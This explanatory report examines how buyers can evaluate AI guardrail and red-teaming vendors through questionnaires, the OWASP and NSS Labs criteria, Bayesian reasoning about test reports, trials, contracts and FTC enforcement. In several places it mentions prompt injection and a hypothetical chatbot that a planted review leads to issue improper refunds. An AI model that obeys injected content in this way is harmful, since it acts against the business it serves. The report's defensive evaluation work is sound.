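Analysts hear things that no attack test measures, such as which vendor doubled its prices or took a month to answer a support request. That makes them useful for narrowing 40 vendors to four, but much less useful for finding out which of the four stops attacks.

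### Questionnaires and certificates

The chain would next send the four vendors a security questionnaire. Many companies use a standard one called SIG, which gained a section on AI risk in 2024, according to the vendor GLACIS (2026). Each vendor's own staff write the answers, and a vendor that once tried ten attacks can truthfully answer yes to "Do you test for prompt injection?"

Some vendors also write questions for buyers to ask. The security company Darktrace offers *The CISO's Guide to Buying AI*, and GLACIS publishes a questionnaire, arguing that SOC 2 alone isn't enough for AI systems. GLACIS is right about SOC 2, but it supports this with an IBM finding that companies using AI heavily in their own defences saved $2.2 million. That finding has no bearing on whether a supplier's AI system is secure. Buyers who use a vendor's questions also risk leaving out ones the vendor would answer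 badly.

Buyers mostly use certificates to screen vendors. Procurement staff may reject a vendor that has no SOC 2 report before anyone looks at its product. The report covers the vendor's controls, not how well its guardrail resists attack, and it cannot help the chain choose between the four vendors on its shortlist once they all have one.

### OWASP's criteria for testing firms

On 4 February 2026 OWASP (2026) published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, a guide to choosing a firm or program to attack one's AI systems. According to Help Net Security, the good signs on its checklist include attacks over several turns that the vendor can reproduce, new findings from tests built for the customer, and people who verify every serious finding. Reports should connect each technical failure to its effect on the business, which for the chain might be the cost of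 a refund the chatbot should not have issued.

Warning signs for buyers include stock jailbreak collections that a vendor passes off as original work, and promises of one-click testing or complete coverage. Another is testing only what a model writes and not how it uses tools, which would miss a chatbot that replies politely while issuing an improper refund.

OWASP also wants buyers to insist on measures they can interpret. For a plain chatbot, these include how often jailbreaks succeed and how often attacks get past the guardrail. For an agent, they include how often it makes unsafe tool calls. Because the testing firm will end up with a list of the buyer's weaknesses, buyers should ask how long it keeps their data and whether it passes any to the companies that supply its models.

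OWASP's download page credits the guide to its GenAI Security Project and names no individual authors. Vendors help fund that project. In March 2026, OWASP announced eight new sponsors, including F5, NeuralTrust and Straiker. Straiker also hosted the project's party at a large security conference. In the announcement, OWASP presents the sale of three former sponsors, SPLX, Lakera and CalypsoAI, to larger companies as a sign of how much its work has shaped the market.

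The sponsors don't seem to have softened the criteria much. The guide warns against scores whose makers don't explain how they calculate severity, which applies to F5's own index, CASI. A sponsor's influence on what the guide leaves out would be harder to see.

The German company usd (2026), which sells penetration tests, called the guide solid but criticised its division of AI systems into simple and advanced. Even a "simple" chatbot can handle sensitive data or trigger actions, as the chain's chatbot does when it issues refunds. The company also thought the guide gave too much prominence to automated tools and too little to the web pages, apps and databases around the model. Both criticisms favour a firm that sells human testing of whole systems, but they are reasonable. A buyer can act on them by telling the testing firm what its system can do, instead of calling it simple or advanced.

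### NSS Labs' questions for guardrail buyers

NSS Labs (2026) published two papers on AI security in March. The second, for companies buying guardrails, has more specific questions than OWASP's. One is whether the logs show which instructions the chatbot followed when two sets conflicted. After a bad refund, the chain could then see whether the chatbot had followed the chain's rules or a planted review. Another is what happens when the guardrail is slow or fails, since some products let messages through unchecked to keep the service running.

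NSS Labs also advises buyers to see the guardrail work on their own documents and data sources, and to ask for detection rates on each underlying model, because an average can hide poor detection on one of them. Its warning signs include a vendor's assurance that "the model handles it", enforcement decisions that nobody can explain, and a claim that the product has never failed in practice, offered in place of a stress test. NSS Labs says that vendors that restrict customers' testing "signal immaturity".

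The paper discusses quantitative criteria but sets no numbers. Detection should be "high" and delay should be within "acceptable thresholds". Two vendors with false-positive rates of 0.5 and 15 percent could both claim to meet that standard, so the chain would have to set its own limits.

Bob Walder and Ian Foo of NSS Labs wrote *Why Enterprises Need a Better Way to Evaluate AI Security* with five contributors from F5, AWS and Microsoft. The paper starts from the premise that safeguards inside the model cannot manage a company's risk alone and that buyers need controls around the model. This is probably correct, but the three companies sell such controls, and their interests may have influenced the premise. NSS Labs sells tests, so it also gains when buyers distrust vendors that avoid them. In the paper, it invites readers to get in touch if they want to see a product tested.

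### How far a good report should move a buyer

Suppose the chain's CISO thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a guardrail works, meaning that it stops enough attacks to be worth its price. The vendor then sends a favourable test report. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the CISO should now hold:

P(works | report) = 0.30 × *a* / (0.30 × *a* + 0.70 × *b*)

Let *a* be the chance that the CISO would see a favourable report if the guardrail works, and *b* the chance if it doesn't. A vendor with a good product nearly always has a favourable report, so let *a* be 95 percent. A vendor with a poor product usually has one too, because it chooses the test and decides what to publish, so let *b* be 80 percent. The probability that the guardrail works then rises from 30 percent to 0.285 / 0.845, or about 34 percent.

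Suppose that an outsider tests the guardrail on attacks the vendor has never seen. A guardrail that works passes this blind test 90 percent of the time, and one that doesn't passes 20 percent of the time. If the buyer gave the guardrail a 30 percent chance of working before the test, a pass raises that to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 66 percent.

The difference comes from the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is about 1.2 for the vendor's report and 4.5 for the blind test. The CISO would need about nine vendor reports, all independent of each other, to learn as much as from one blind test. A missing report is more informative than a favourable one. Five percent of vendors with good products have no favourable report to show, compared with 20 percent of those with poor ones, so if the report is missing, the probability falls to about 10 percent.

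A vendor can reach a figure like 80 percent by running several honest tests and publishing only the best result. If the tests are independent, use different attacks, and are each as strict as the blind one, a poor guardrail passes at least one of *k* tests with probability 1 − 0.8^*k*.

| Tests run, best result published | Favourable report if the guardrail works | Favourable report if it doesn't | CISO's probability after reading it |
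|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 54% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 49% | 47% |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 67% | 39% |
| 7 | Nearly 100% | 79% | 35% |

With seven tests, the report is worth little more than the one that began at 34 percent. But if the vendor published all seven results, six passes would raise the probability above 99 percent, and three would lower it to about 1 percent. The real figures would be less extreme, because tests of the same product share some of its blind spots. A vendor with three passes out of seven could still send out only the three favourable reports.

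The same calculation can be used to work out how much better evidence is worth. Suppose the guardrail costs $40,000 a year and is worth $100,000 a year to the chain if it works, and nothing if it doesn't. With a 30 percent chance of working, its expected value is $30,000. The vendor's report raises that chance to 34 percent and the value to about $34,000, which is still less than the guardrail costs, so the report doesn't change the decision. A pass in the blind test raises the value to about $66,000, or $26,000 more than the cost, so the chain should buy. The guardrail has a 41 percent chance of passing, which makes the average gain from testing about $10,600. The chain should pay up to that much for the test.

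### Five questions and a trial

The values of *a* and *b* depend on who chose the test, whether the attacks, settings and pass mark were fixed beforehand, and whether the vendor published every result. The chain can ask about all three. These factors mostly affect *b*, because each choice left to the vendor gives a poor product another way to look good. A vendor that announces its test and publication date in advance gives up most of those choices.

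The chain should also ask whether somebody else can rerun the test, as Promptfoo's published settings for its GPT-5.2 test allow.

The last question is whether the test matches the buyer's own system. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET compare red teaming to testing a bank's security. A team can pick the locks or try to fool the staff, and the tools for one job may get in the way of the other. If the team tests the wrong thing, the bank gains only false confidence. The chain would learn little about planted reviews from a test on messages typed by customers, even if the vendor ran it perfectly.

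The chain can answer most of these questions at once by running its own trial. Vendors often offer to run one themselves, in which they install the guardrail, adjust it and demonstrate it on attacks they know it catches. A month on live traffic can show how often the guardrail blocks honest customers, but may include too few attacks to measure detection. If the chatbot receives 20,000 messages that month and 1 in 10,000 is an attack, the trial will include only about two attacks.

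The chain therefore has to plant attacks, preferably ones that the vendors haven't seen, and write down the pass mark beforehand. It can send the same attacks to two guardrails at once. Only the attacks that one guardrail catches and the other misses help compare them. Suppose that out of 100 attacks, guardrail A catches 15 that B misses, and B catches 5 that A misses. Two equally good guardrails would produce a split at least that uneven about 4 percent of the time. With a split of 8 to 4, the figure would be 39 percent, so the chain might as well choose on price.

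### What the contract can add

A trial tests one version of the product in one month. NSS Labs advises buyers to negotiate the right to keep testing after they sign, including regular red-team exercises and automated attempts to bypass the guardrail. The vendor's standard terms may otherwise forbid such tests. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*, written for public buyers, also recommends procedures for handling incidents and returning to an earlier version, and vendor commitments to disclose changes.

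The chain could also ask the vendor to refund its fee if the guardrail fails an agreed test. With the blind test above, a vendor would expect to refund 10 percent of such contracts if its product works and 80 percent if it doesn't. Accepting the clause is therefore better evidence than another report would be, although a small start-up with a good product might refuse because it could not afford a few unlucky refunds.

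Governments can impose terms that a furniture chain could only request. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, issued a contract clause for language models on 28 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause applies to new GSA tenders from 19 October when a language model is an important part of the product and will receive or produce government data. The clause might cover guardrails, since most are language models and read every message.

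Much of the evidence that the clause requires is paperwork. A contractor has to vet the subcontractors that handle government data, and it can use their attestations and existing audit or certification materials to show that it has done so, as Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains. A report like those Delve's clients received might have satisfied a contractor that didn't read it closely.

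FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that other parts of the clause let agencies run their own automated assessments of a model's safety, truthfulness and bias, and suspend its use at any time. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A contractor probably couldn't use a standard ban on testing to block those assessments.

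The contractor must give 30 days' notice before it replaces the model, and must report within seven days any change that materially weakens the safeguards. But the government depends on the contractor to notice such changes, and a contractor that uses another company's model may not know about them.

The US military is further behind. A defence law enacted on 18 December 2025 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI in consultation with industry and universities (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). According to *CMMC for AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the requirements will reach contractors through defence procurement rules, but the law sets no deadline for implementing them. The military's general cybersecurity certificate began with a similar provision in the defence law for 2020 and took years to finish.

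### When an accuracy claim is false

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised the tool as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found it was 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text. If half the texts in that test were AI-written, guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. If the tool was also equally accurate on AI and human text, a teacher who thought there was a 50 percent chance that a pupil had used AI should have raised that estimate only to 53 percent after the tool flagged the pupil's work.

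The gap came from a mismatch between training and use. The FTC alleged that the model had learned to classify academic writing, while the company claimed accuracy "across all types of text" (quoted in Federal Register, 2025). PIGuard's poor result on AgentDojo had a similar cause.

The final order, which the FTC approved on 28 August 2025 according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, bars Workado from advertising accuracy without competent and reliable evidence. Because Workado settled, no court decided what counts as such evidence. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring expects the standard to require information about how a company trained and tested its model. The same requirement might force guardrail vendors to disclose any overlap between training and test data.

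An earlier FTC case was more closely related to security. In November 2024 the agency settled with Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, over claims about how well the scanners told weapons from harmless objects. The settlement stopped the advertising and let some schools cancel their contracts.

Guardrail claims would be harder to challenge than Workado's. A vendor that advertises "98 percent detection" without naming the attacks can respond to any bad result by saying its figure referred to different attacks. The FTC also focuses mostly on protecting consumers and small businesses, and may expect a company with its own CISO and lawyers to protect itself.

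Vendors that sell to the government face a larger risk. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady run of settlements in 2025 between the Justice Department and contractors that had accepted cybersecurity terms without doing the work to comply. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim can owe three times the government's loss. A false attestation under the GSA clause could lead to the same kind of case.

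No regulator seems to have brought a case in 2026 over the accuracy of a guardrail or an AI attack test. The proposed class action that names Delve concerns compliance work and a data breach. The lack of such cases doesn't show that vendors' claims are accurate, because missed attacks can go unnoticed, and a company that discovers one has little reason to announce it.
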